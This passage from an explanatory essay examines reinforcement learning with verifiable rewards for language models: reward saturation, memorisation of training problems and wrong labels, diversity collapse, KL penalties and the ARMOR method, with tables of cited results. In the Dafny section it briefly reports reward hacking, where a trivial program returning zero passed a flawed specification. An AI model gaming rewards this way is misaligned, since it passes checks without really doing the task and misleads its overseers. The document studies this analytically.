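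How far memorisation can go depends on how often each problem repeats. With $n$ different problems and $B$ problems per batch, each problem appears about $tB/n$ times in $t$ steps. With 64 problems per batch, each problem in a set of eight appears eight times per step, while each problem in a set of 2,048 appears once every 32 steps.

Even a single pass through the data can cause some memorisation. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions, using each question once. They collected false statements from reasoning that had earned reward by ending in a right answer, and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After the update, the models chose the false statement 4.83 points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set.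 The effect was strongest on questions that the models seldom got right, as expected, since GRPO gives rare successes larger advantages. It was almost as strong when the model had retracted the statement later in the same answer. These are small changes in factual recall, and they don't show how fast a model can memorise answers to mathematics problems.

### Saturation with eight training problems

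Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, mainly measured how fast the reward rose. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised in mathematics, and two Llama models from Meta. The training problems came from mathematics, science (physics, chemistry and biology) and graph puzzles, in sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. Each run lasted 496 updates, with 64 problems per update and eight answers per problem.

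For each model, the team kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, then sampled evenly across those success counts. This largely removes differences in starting difficulty, though it means the models trained on different problems.

With $\bar r_t$ for the average training reward at update $t$ and $T$ for the last update, the saturation step is

$$t_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\,t \le T-50 \;:\; \bar r_t \ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\,\}$$

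where $\bar r_{\max}$ is the highest reward in the run. The measure is relative, so a run that stalls at a reward of 0.4 also saturates. If $M(t)$ is accuracy on some test at update $t$, the gains before and after saturation are

$$\Delta_{\text{sat}} = M(t_{\text{sat}}) - M(0), \qquad \Delta_{\text{post}} = \max_{t_{\text{sat}} \le t \le T} M(t) - M(t_{\text{sat}})$$

The table shows the results of training on eight problems, in percentage points. The second test for the mathematics and science runs is SCP-Hard, a set of 50 difficult science questions. The second test for the graph runs is a puzzle called Quantum Lock.

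| Trained on | Model | Saturation step | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | Second test, before | Second test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
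| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Graphs | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Graphs | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The formula cannot give a negative gain after saturation, because the maximum includes the saturation step, so the −1.9 must come from a different calculation. The paper's appendix also gives Llama's SCP-Hard gain as 2.0 instead of 3.9, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH-500 gain as 42.6 instead of 32.1.

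Rahman and colleagues conclude that how long training reward keeps rising largely determines whether a model generalises. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's reward rose for 302 steps and the model improved on both tests, while Llama's reward reached its maximum in 55 steps and the model improved much less. They interpret Llama's fast rise as memorisation.

A comparison with larger training sets complicates that reading. At step 55, a Llama run on 2,048 mathematics problems had used each problem fewer than two times on average, while the run on eight problems had used each one 440 times. The larger run scored 0.9 points lower on the in-domain tests and 1.5 points higher on SCP-Hard, so up to that point, memorising eight problems had barely hurt Llama's performance on new ones. The harm came later, when nearly every answer to the eight problems was right and GRPO had little left to learn from, while larger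 sets still supplied problems with mixed results. According to Rahman and colleagues, Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

### Reasoning that does not support the answer

If Llama had memorised its answers, its reasoning should often fail to lead to them. Rahman and colleagues therefore measured reasoning faithfulness, the extent to which the written steps justify the final answer. At selected checkpoints, they had OpenAI's o3 model grade 16 responses to each of eight training problems as aligned (1), partially aligned (½) or misaligned (0). A response with a wrong answer can still count as aligned if its steps lead to that answer.

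On mathematics, a much smaller share of correct answers were aligned for Llama than for the Qwen models. Llama's answers to the training problems followed more distinct lines of reasoning than Qwen's did, so a lack of variety did not cause the difference.

The measure separated the models less well on science, where nearly all their correct answers were aligned, and on graphs, where Llama and Qwen had similar shares of aligned answers. To tell the models apart there, the team had to count the variety of reasoning among aligned answers only. The check on the grader, o3, was also limited. Two other models agreed with it fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the comparison used outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, not from Llama, whose low score is the key finding.

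### Training on wrong labels

Training on wrong labels is a more direct test of memorisation. If half the problems in a training set are assigned random wrong answers, no general method can earn full reward, so a model that does must have memorised answers to individual problems.

Rahman and colleagues replaced 0 to 90 per cent of the labels in sets of 2,048 problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer in 96 attempts. Test accuracy hardly changed for most models with up to 30 per cent of the labels wrong. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70 per cent wrong, but Llama's test accuracy fell once half the labels were wrong. Llama's reward curves on mathematics were nearly identical whatever the share of wrong labels.

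This is the best evidence in the study that Llama was memorising, but it is not proof. A model that converges on its most common answer to each problem would also match many of these wrong labels, because those labels were common answers to begin with.

A model can fit a wrong label only if it sometimes produces that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) divides wrong labels into active and inactive ones on this basis. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem with different labels, and the wrong label that the model could memorise did more damage than the one it could not. The model's best score on MATH-500 was 74.8 per cent with the original label, 12.8. It was 57.0 per cent with "4", a wrong answer that the model sometimes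 gave, and 64.4 per cent with a huge number that it never guessed.

Qwen is also less resistant to wrong labels than it appears. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked supposedly wrong labels from earlier research and removed 16.4 per cent of the data, mostly because the labels were right. When trained on the remaining wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned an average reward 149 per cent higher than when trained on correct ones, but its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower. The model could easily reproduce the wrong labels because they were its own earlier answers.

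The same problem may affect the Llama–Qwen comparison. When a model often gives an answer that the checker rejects, it is likely that the label is faulty or that the answer is right but in an unexpected form. If Qwen's "wrong" labels included more of these cases than Llama's, Qwen would seem more robust than it is.

### Preparing Llama differently

Rahman and colleagues also tried to change how Llama learns. They started from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which has had no instruction training. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some copies on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained every copy on solutions to the same 43,500 problems, giving some copies the full reasoning and others only the final write-up.

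When reinforcement learning used eight problems, the copies that had learned from full reasoning took longer to saturate and improved more on new problems. Their reasoning was also more often aligned with their answers. The copy with both the extra mathematical text and full reasoning did best when trained on eight problems, when trained with 70 per cent wrong labels, and when rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Extra text without full reasoning helped modestly, and only with wrong labels.

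So rapid saturation is not a fixed trait of Llama models. But the preparation changed the model's knowledge, starting accuracy and answer style as well as its faithfulness. Any of these could have slowed saturation and, separately, improved generalisation, so the experiment does not show that slower reward growth causes better generalisation. Testing that would require slowing reward growth alone, for example by lowering the learning rate on the same starting model.

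### Other explanations for the contrast

The link between speed and generalisation mostly disappears within a model family. The correlation between the saturation step and the gain on MATH-500 before saturation is 0.79 across the eight runs in the table, but 0.03 among the five Qwen runs. Almost all of the relationship therefore comes from the difference between Qwen and Llama, which also differ in many ways besides speed.

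After the two smallest Qwen models were trained on eight mathematics problems, the slower one, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gained more on SCP-Hard, but the faster one gained more on MATH-500 and the other three science tests. On Quantum Lock, Llama-3.1-8B, which saturated at step 29, gained the most of any model.

Starting accuracy explains much of the pattern on MATH-500. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the scores before training were 3.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 40.8 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After training on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B had gained the most and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the least.

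A model can score low before training because its answers are badly formatted. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B put its result in a box, as the scorer required, in only 60 per cent of its answers to MATH-500. Wang and colleagues trained it with a reward for giving a readable final answer, right or wrong, and its accuracy rose from 36.0 to 65.0 per cent. When they instead trained it on one problem with a reward for the right answer, accuracy rose to 72.8 per cent. Learning to give a readable answer could account for nearly 80 per cent of the gain from training on that problem.

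When a second model judged the untrained model's answers without regard to boxes, accuracy was still only 35.8 per cent, so missing boxes don't explain most of its errors. About 40 per cent of its answers fell into repetition, and many probably never reached a result. Only 2 per cent of Llama's answers did the same, so it had little left to learn about stopping and giving an answer. Learning to do so is a real improvement that carries over to new problems, but it is not new mathematical ability.

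Qwen may also have been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question, accurately completed more than half of the questions. Part of Qwen's gain on that test may therefore come from memorised problems, even though its training reward grew slowly.

SCP-Hard is the fairer comparison, because the team chose questions that the untrained models from both families rarely solved. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still gained more on it, improving by 10.5 points, compared with 3.9 for the model from the other family (2.0 according to the appendix). This is modest evidence because SCP-Hard has only 50 questions.

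### Improvement after saturation on one problem

Wang and colleagues found that a model can keep improving on other problems after its training accuracy quickly saturates. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and eight answers per copy, for a total of 1,024 answers. Training accuracy levelled off near 100 per cent before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When they trained on a different problem, average test accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

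Training on the single wind problem gave an average of 35.0 per cent, about as good as the 35.9 per cent from training on 1,209 problems. It gave better results outside mathematics. On ARC-Easy, accuracy rose from 48.0 to 52.0 per cent after training on that problem and fell to 42.2 per cent after training on the 1,209 problems.

The model eventually overfit. By step 1,860, its answers to the wind problem mixed the right calculation with multilingual gibberish. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it scored 74 per cent on MATH-500. A model can therefore reason unfaithfully on a training problem and still reason soundly on others.

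Learning could continue because training accuracy never quite reached 100 per cent. The training objective included an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output and so causes occasional mistakes. When one answer in eight is wrong, GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65 and each right answer +0.38, so these answers still change the model. Without the bonus, test accuracy improved little after step 150.

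This helps reconcile the result with the small gains after saturation in the eight-problem runs, which had no entropy bonus. Those runs were also much shorter. Each of Wang's steps contained eight updates, so a full eight-problem run of 496 updates corresponds to only 62 of Wang's steps.

The counterexample has limits. Average accuracy rose by 17.4 points in total, so about four-fifths of the gain came before step 100. The team also picked the checkpoint with the best test average, which overstates the late gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on the same problem, improved only from 17.5 to 19.0 per cent on average, and in almost all its runs, including those on the full set, accuracy began to fall before step 200. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that training on one example works only when the model already suits the task. On logic puzzles, models quickly fitted the example and improved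 on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

### Detecting which problems a model trained on

A model that has memorised its training problems should behave differently on them than on similar problems it never saw. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, built a detector, DIBA, to find this difference. For each problem, DIBA samples answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning and measures how much the success rate and the token probabilities changed. A classifier combines these measurements into a score for how likely the problem is to have been in the training set.

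In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics, DIBA scored a random training problem higher than a random unused one 71 to 84 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. DIBA did little better than guessing early in training, but improved as the gap between reward on training problems and unused ones widened.

Part of that link comes from DIBA's design, which uses the success rate on each problem as an input. Changes in token probabilities are more independent evidence, and they were the most useful single measurement when almost no false alarms were allowed.

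DIBA worked best on problems that the model solved sometimes but not always, both before and after training. It ranked these correctly 77 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the model and algorithm. On problems that the model had always solved, which provide no training signal for GRPO, DIBA's accuracy was close to chance. Its false alarms were mostly easy problems that the model had got better at without training on them.

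In these results, identifiable traces are associated with the gap between training and held-out reward, not with how fast reward rises. A developer can measure that gap with a set of held-out problems and does not need a detector.

### When a steep curve is informative

Whether fast reward growth is a sign of memorisation depends mostly on how many times the problems are repeated. On the first pass through the data, training reward tracks held-out accuracy, so a steep rise means the model has learned something that carries over to new problems from the same source, even if only how to present an answer. The same rise over hundreds of repetitions of a few problems is weak evidence of improvement on new ones. Moderate repetition seems fairly safe. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) held total training fixed and found clear overfitting only when each problem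 appeared 100 times.

Starting difficulty matters here too, as it does when comparing mixtures. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes most reward gains to easy problems and few to hard ones. Splitting the reward curve by starting success rate would show whether easy problems account for most of the growth.

Fast reward growth is most useful as a reason to check held-out accuracy, $H$, on problems with the same range of difficulty. If $H$ climbs with training reward, the speed is not a concern. If training reward approaches its ceiling while $H$ barely moves, the model is probably memorising. Slow reward growth does not rule out memorisation. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training accuracy kept rising over 20 passes through the data after validation accuracy had levelled off.

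Developers can also measure how much reward a model could get from memorisation alone. They can repeat the run with some labels replaced by wrong answers that the model sometimes gives, and track reward on those problems separately. If reward on the mislabelled problems rises as fast as reward on the correctly labelled ones, the original reward curve is not evidence that the model has learned to solve the problems.

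## Training on after held-out accuracy has stopped rising

Following a single run over time avoids most of the difficulties of comparing reward curves, because the starting model, training problems and scoring rule stay the same. Even within one run, though, training reward can keep rising long after accuracy on new problems has levelled off.

In its main run, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, on the roughly 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. For the first five epochs, success on the training problems and accuracy on MATH-500 rose together. Between epochs 5 and 20, training success rose from 68.69 to 77.06 per cent, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at around 72 per cent.

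Over the run, training shifted towards problems the model could already solve. Problems it answered correctly in seven or eight of eight attempts accounted for 16.0 per cent of the training weight early on and 64.3 per cent later.

### A narrower range of answers

Those last fifteen epochs also had a cost that ordinary accuracy does not capture. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

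$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 mostly reflects whether the model can solve a problem at all. The table shows both, averaged over OlympiadBench (675 olympiad problems) and Minerva (272 undergraduate problems in mathematics and science).

| Checkpoint | Success on training problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 26.5% | 79.7% |
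| Epoch 5 | 68.7% | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 77.1% | 37.7% | 70.6% |

About half the loss in pass@256 came in the first five epochs, when pass@1 rose by almost 11 points. The other half came later, when pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because they weight problems differently. Suppose a model solves one problem 80 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to 0.2 per cent. Average pass@1 rises from 0.41 to 0.45, but average pass@256 falls from 0.997 to 0.70, because 256 tries are no longer almost certain to include a correct answer to the second problem.

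As described earlier, training reinforces the model's most common correct solution most often, which makes that solution even more common and narrows the range of answers. Once nearly every answer to a problem is correct, further updates can improve accuracy on that problem very little, and they mainly make the model more likely to give the solution it already favours.

This cannot noticeably lower pass@256 on the solved problem, because even at $p = 1/8$ the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about $10^{-15}$. The damage must reach other problems through the shared parameters, probably because training on easy problems strengthens habits that displace the rarer approaches harder problems need. The team measured success rates rather than solution methods, so this displacement is an inference.

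The algorithm may make the narrowing worse. The main run appears to have used REINFORCE, since its final pass@256 matches that of the study's REINFORCE baseline. REINFORCE is a simpler method than GRPO and compares each reward with a running average instead of with the rest of its group. It keeps reinforcing right answers when all eight are right, whereas GRPO gives them an advantage of zero. But GRPO narrowed the range too, with pass@256 on MATH-500 falling from 96.2 to 93.0 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent for REINFORCE.

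To find out which updates cause the decline, the team trained versions of the model that learned only from problems with a particular number of right answers out of eight. Learning only from problems with no right answers raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two tests. On the harder tests, learning from problems with higher success rates tended to produce larger declines. However, the kind of update also changes with the success rate. When all eight answers are wrong, training only makes wrong answers less likely, and when all eight are right, it only makes right answers more likely. The difference in results may therefore come from reinforcing right answers, not from the ease of the problems.

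Training also added some abilities. Across OlympiadBench, Minerva and AIME 2025, the starting model failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems. The final model solved 38 of these at least once, but it failed every attempt on 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model had solved. Chance explains some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts can easily fail every attempt the next time. But the starting model had solved 32 of the 152 problems at least five times. If training had not changed the model's ability on a problem, and five of the 512 attempts by the two models succeeded, all five would be among the starting model's 256 attempts only about 3 per cent of the time.

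Stopping early preserves some of this range but has a drawback. The table shows checkpoints from another run, which gave less weight to right answers than to wrong ones.

| Epochs | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 37.3% | 74.9% | 37.6% | 78.3% |
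| 20 | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |

Here pass@1 rose a further two to three points after epoch 5. The value of the extra epochs depends on whether users will take a single answer from the model or check many attempts. The gains are modest compared with the variation in the study's own results, which list the final MATH-500 accuracy for this method as 75.5 per cent in one table and 76.5 in another.

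The team's own remedy trains only on problems with three or fewer right answers out of eight, and gives two-thirds of the weight to those with no right answers. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the starting model's on all four tests, but its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 2.5 points below GRPO's. The team ran each method only once, and used the same set of training problems for all of them.

### Runs in which held-out scores fall

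Accuracy can also fall while training reward rises. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training reward climbed steadily, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 37.13 per cent at step 140 and then declined. The reward and the test both checked whether the final answer was right, so a mismatch between them cannot explain the decline.

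At 512 problems per step, the model had been through the training set about four times when its accuracy peaked. Qwen3-8B-Base, another Alibaba model, peaked after only 70 steps, or about two passes. DAPO discards some of the problems it samples, so the true numbers of passes are somewhat higher, but still far below the 100 repetitions at which *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found clear overfitting. The number of repetitions alone therefore does not determine when accuracy peaks.

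The main weakness is the test, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Averaging 32 answers per problem gives a precise score on those 30, but little evidence of how the model would do on others. Huang and colleagues chart the fall only on this test, so it is unclear whether the model also got worse at science or general knowledge.

There is less evidence from outside mathematics. In the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier uses mathematical proof to check each program against a formal specification. From step 430 to step 500, training reward rose from 0.595 to 0.752, while average reward on 265 held-out tasks fell from 0.581 to 0.539. The training figures appear to come from single batches of 16 tasks, so much of the rise could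 depend on which tasks were in each batch.

The Dafny reward was also flawed. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Other specifications included a function that already computed the answer. The run therefore mixes over-optimisation on the training distribution with reward hacking.

*BuggyMLE* (2026) trained agents to repair machine-learning code containing deliberately inserted bugs. Held-out scores fell in all three of its training schedules: after step 150 with easy tasks, after step 400 with hard tasks, and, when difficulty increased in stages, after 72 steps of the final stage. *RLoop* (2025) calls this kind of decline "RL overfitting" and links it to models forgetting earlier abilities during training.

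### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual defence against such declines is a KL penalty. The KL divergence between two probability distributions depends on which one comes first. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the two versions are

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \text{forward KL} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

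Reverse KL averages over the current model's answers, so it is high when the model gives answers that the reference would rarely give. Forward KL averages over the reference's answers, so it is high when the model stops giving answers that the reference often gives.

Suppose the reference solves a problem by method A half the time and by method B the other half. As the model shifts towards A, the two measures grow very differently:

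| Share of method A | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

Reverse KL cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, in this example, because even a model that uses only A is using a method the reference often uses. Forward KL grows without limit as the model's use of B approaches zero. Most training systems penalise reverse KL, which is easier to estimate from the model's own answers. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta$, giving up method B entirely therefore lowers the reward by at most $0.69\beta$, which is 0.0007 at $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$.

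### Why weak penalties only delayed the fall

Huang and colleagues resumed training Qwen2.5-Math-7B from its best checkpoint, at step 140, with penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 on divergence from that checkpoint. With the three weaker penalties, accuracy on AIME 2024 still fell, though later than with no penalty. With a penalty of 1.0, accuracy was stable but stopped improving. A different way of estimating the divergence gave the same pattern.

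As noted earlier, the best policy under a (reverse) KL penalty weights each answer by its reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the answer's reward. This helps explain the dilemma. In one hypothetical kind of problem, a shortcut supplies half of the reference's answers and earns 0.05 more reward than the general method that supplies the other half. In another, the reference uses a superior method only 1 per cent of the time, and that method earns 1.0 where the usual one earns 0.5. The table shows how often the best policy uses the shortcut and the superior method.

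| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of the shortcut | Share of the superior method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 1.6% |

A weak penalty allows both changes and a strong one blocks both, because the penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, not on whether the change is good. In this example 0.1 is a tolerable compromise, but in the experiment it was not, possibly because the penalty applies only to answers to training problems and so limits changes on AIME problems only indirectly.

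Huang and colleagues blame the use of reverse KL as the penalty, because it is "mode-seeking", meaning that it lets a model settle on one cluster of good answers and neglect the rest. As they strengthened the penalty, reverse KL dropped sharply but forward KL dropped much more slowly, which suggests that the model was losing solutions that the reference model used.

They cite *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) in support, but that paper disputes the simple version of this account. Reverse KL forces a choice between clusters when the model is too simple to represent both, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, but a language model can represent both. The policy it should converge to depends on the rewards, the reference and the strength of the penalty. If methods A and B earn equal reward, the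 best policy keeps them at 50 per cent each under any positive penalty. If one earns 0.1 more and the penalty is 0.001, the best policy favours it by a factor of about $10^{43}$.

On this view, the high forward KL is a sign of narrowing, and the direction of the penalty is not its main cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces the pressure towards narrowing to the goal of maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty only opposes.

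Switching to forward KL may not help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got better results from reverse KL, perhaps because forward KL kept the answers too varied. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also gives an argument for reverse KL, which is that it only requires the model to put weight on some high-reward answers, so the model can move towards them from its existing behaviour and leave the rest of its knowledge largely unchanged.

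Penalties have also worked better in other studies. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), even a penalty of 0.0001 prevented training from collapsing, though this is a different failure from held-out accuracy falling while reward rises. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept a penalty throughout a long run and periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. Without these resets, the penalty increasingly dominated the objective and the updates shrank.

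Earlier experiments with learned reward models showed a similar delay. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its start, so the penalty acted like early stopping.

### Adding right answers from an earlier checkpoint

*ARMOR* drops the penalty and changes the groups of answers instead. For each problem, a copy of the best checkpoint writes four answers, and one correct answer from these is added to the current model's answers. Because this "anchor" is always correct, it always gets a positive advantage, so training keeps raising the probability of solutions that the earlier checkpoint would have written. Generating the extra answers increases the compute used for sampling by about a quarter.

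The method skips a problem if all four of the checkpoint's answers are wrong. If the checkpoint solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, the method skips it 66 per cent of the time, so the method also shifts training away from the hardest problems.

A further change affects how far one update can move the model. DAPO compares the new probability of each token with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the model that wrote the answers. Once the probability of a token in a right answer has risen by 28 per cent, DAPO gives no further reward for raising it. *ARMOR* makes the comparison with a mixed policy instead:

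$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\pi + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

With $\epsilon$ for the permitted rise, the ceiling on the token's new probability becomes

$$(1+\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}} + \epsilon\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, $\epsilon = 0.28$ and $\alpha = 0.9375$. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference gives it 0.50, the ordinary ceiling is 0.0128 and the mixed one is about 0.022. The model can therefore recover a step it has abandoned much faster if the reference used that step often.

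Huang and colleagues trained each model until its accuracy fell, then resumed training from its best checkpoint with the new method. They also tried the method with QAE, an algorithm that compares each reward with a quantile of the group's rewards instead of the average. The table shows average accuracy in per cent before and after the extra training.

| Model and algorithm | Extra steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
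|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 200 | 37.1 → 43.0 | 15.2 → 18.1 | 69.4 → 76.1 | 38.3 → 42.5 | 43.9 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 240 | 39.8 → 41.6 | 16.0 → 16.2 | 73.5 → 76.6 | 40.8 → 39.0 | 43.3 → 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 220 | 37.0 → 48.1 | 28.1 → 34.5 | 71.7 → 80.4 | 49.9 → 56.3 | 65.6 → 68.9 |

The team chose every checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024, which inflates the scores in that column. The other columns are better evidence, especially GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), because they test material outside the mathematical training data. Scores on both rose with DAPO and fell slightly with QAE. The team suggests that QAE may discard many anchor answers, because it gives about 80 per cent of answers an advantage of zero.

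The extra training did not narrow the range of answers overall. Average pass@16 on the three mathematics tests rose from 60.5 to 62.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, stayed at 56.8 with QAE, and rose from 70.6 to 72.2 for Qwen3-8B-Base. These figures start from the best checkpoint, so they do not show whether earlier training had already narrowed the range.

Separate tests of the two changes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest that the mixed policy raises peak accuracy, while the anchors keep accuracy stable. With the mixed policy but no anchors, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose above 40 per cent and then fell. With anchors but the ordinary comparison, it stayed stable but reached a lower peak. Accuracy also recovered when the full method started from a degraded checkpoint at step 200, so the decline was at least partly reversible, although starting from step 140 led to a higher peak.

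The Qwen3-8B-Base result is harder to attribute to preserving old solutions. For the first 180 of its 220 extra steps, the team reset the reference after every step, so the anchors came from the current model. During those steps, the mixed comparison amounts to ordinary DAPO with a slightly higher ceiling. Much of the improvement in that run may therefore come from adding an extra correct answer to each group and skipping the hardest problems. The team found that resetting after every step eventually led to a decline, and that freezing the reference later prevented it.

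### Lower training reward without better generalisation

Generalisation can worsen as the training reward rises, but Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, provide evidence against the idea that holding the reward down would help, although they did not set out to test it.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and training adds an update $\Delta W$ to each one. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the update into simple components:

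$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component responds to one pattern in the layer's input, $v_i$, and adds one pattern, $u_i$, to the layer's output with strength $\sigma_i$. The strongest is called the rank-1 component. Earlier research had found that adding only this component, scaled up to the size of the full update, to the original model reproduced almost all of the improvement in reasoning.

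Ye and colleagues applied the same idea during training. Every ten steps, they calculated the total update since the start, kept only its rank-1 component, added that to the original parameters and continued from there. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles and Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, using GRPO in both cases.

Ordinary training reached a clearly higher training reward but only slightly better test accuracy. Ye and colleagues call this "implicit reward overfitting". They argue that the discarded components raise reward on the training problems without helping on new ones.

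That reading holds only if the model fitted particular training problems, which it could do only if those problems repeat or resemble one another more than they resemble the test problems. The Countdown run lasted six hours on one graphics processor, with 32 puzzles per step, so it may not have covered the training set even once. In that case, training reward and test accuracy measure nearly the same ability, and the gap could come from how the team sampled and scored the answers. Training reward also rises when a model gives its most likely answer more often, even if that answer stays the same.

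Test accuracy did not improve with the lower reward, and scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, were markedly lower than after ordinary training. Ye and colleagues conclude that the method is not a useful way to improve RLVR. Similarly, the strong KL penalty in *ARMOR* prevented the decline only by stopping progress.

Repeatedly replacing the parameters might have disrupted training, so Ye and colleagues also extracted the rank-1 component just once, after training had finished. They did this for five existing models and tested them on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and safety. Sixteen of the 20 scores fell. These are the results in per cent, before and after extraction:

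| Trained model | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
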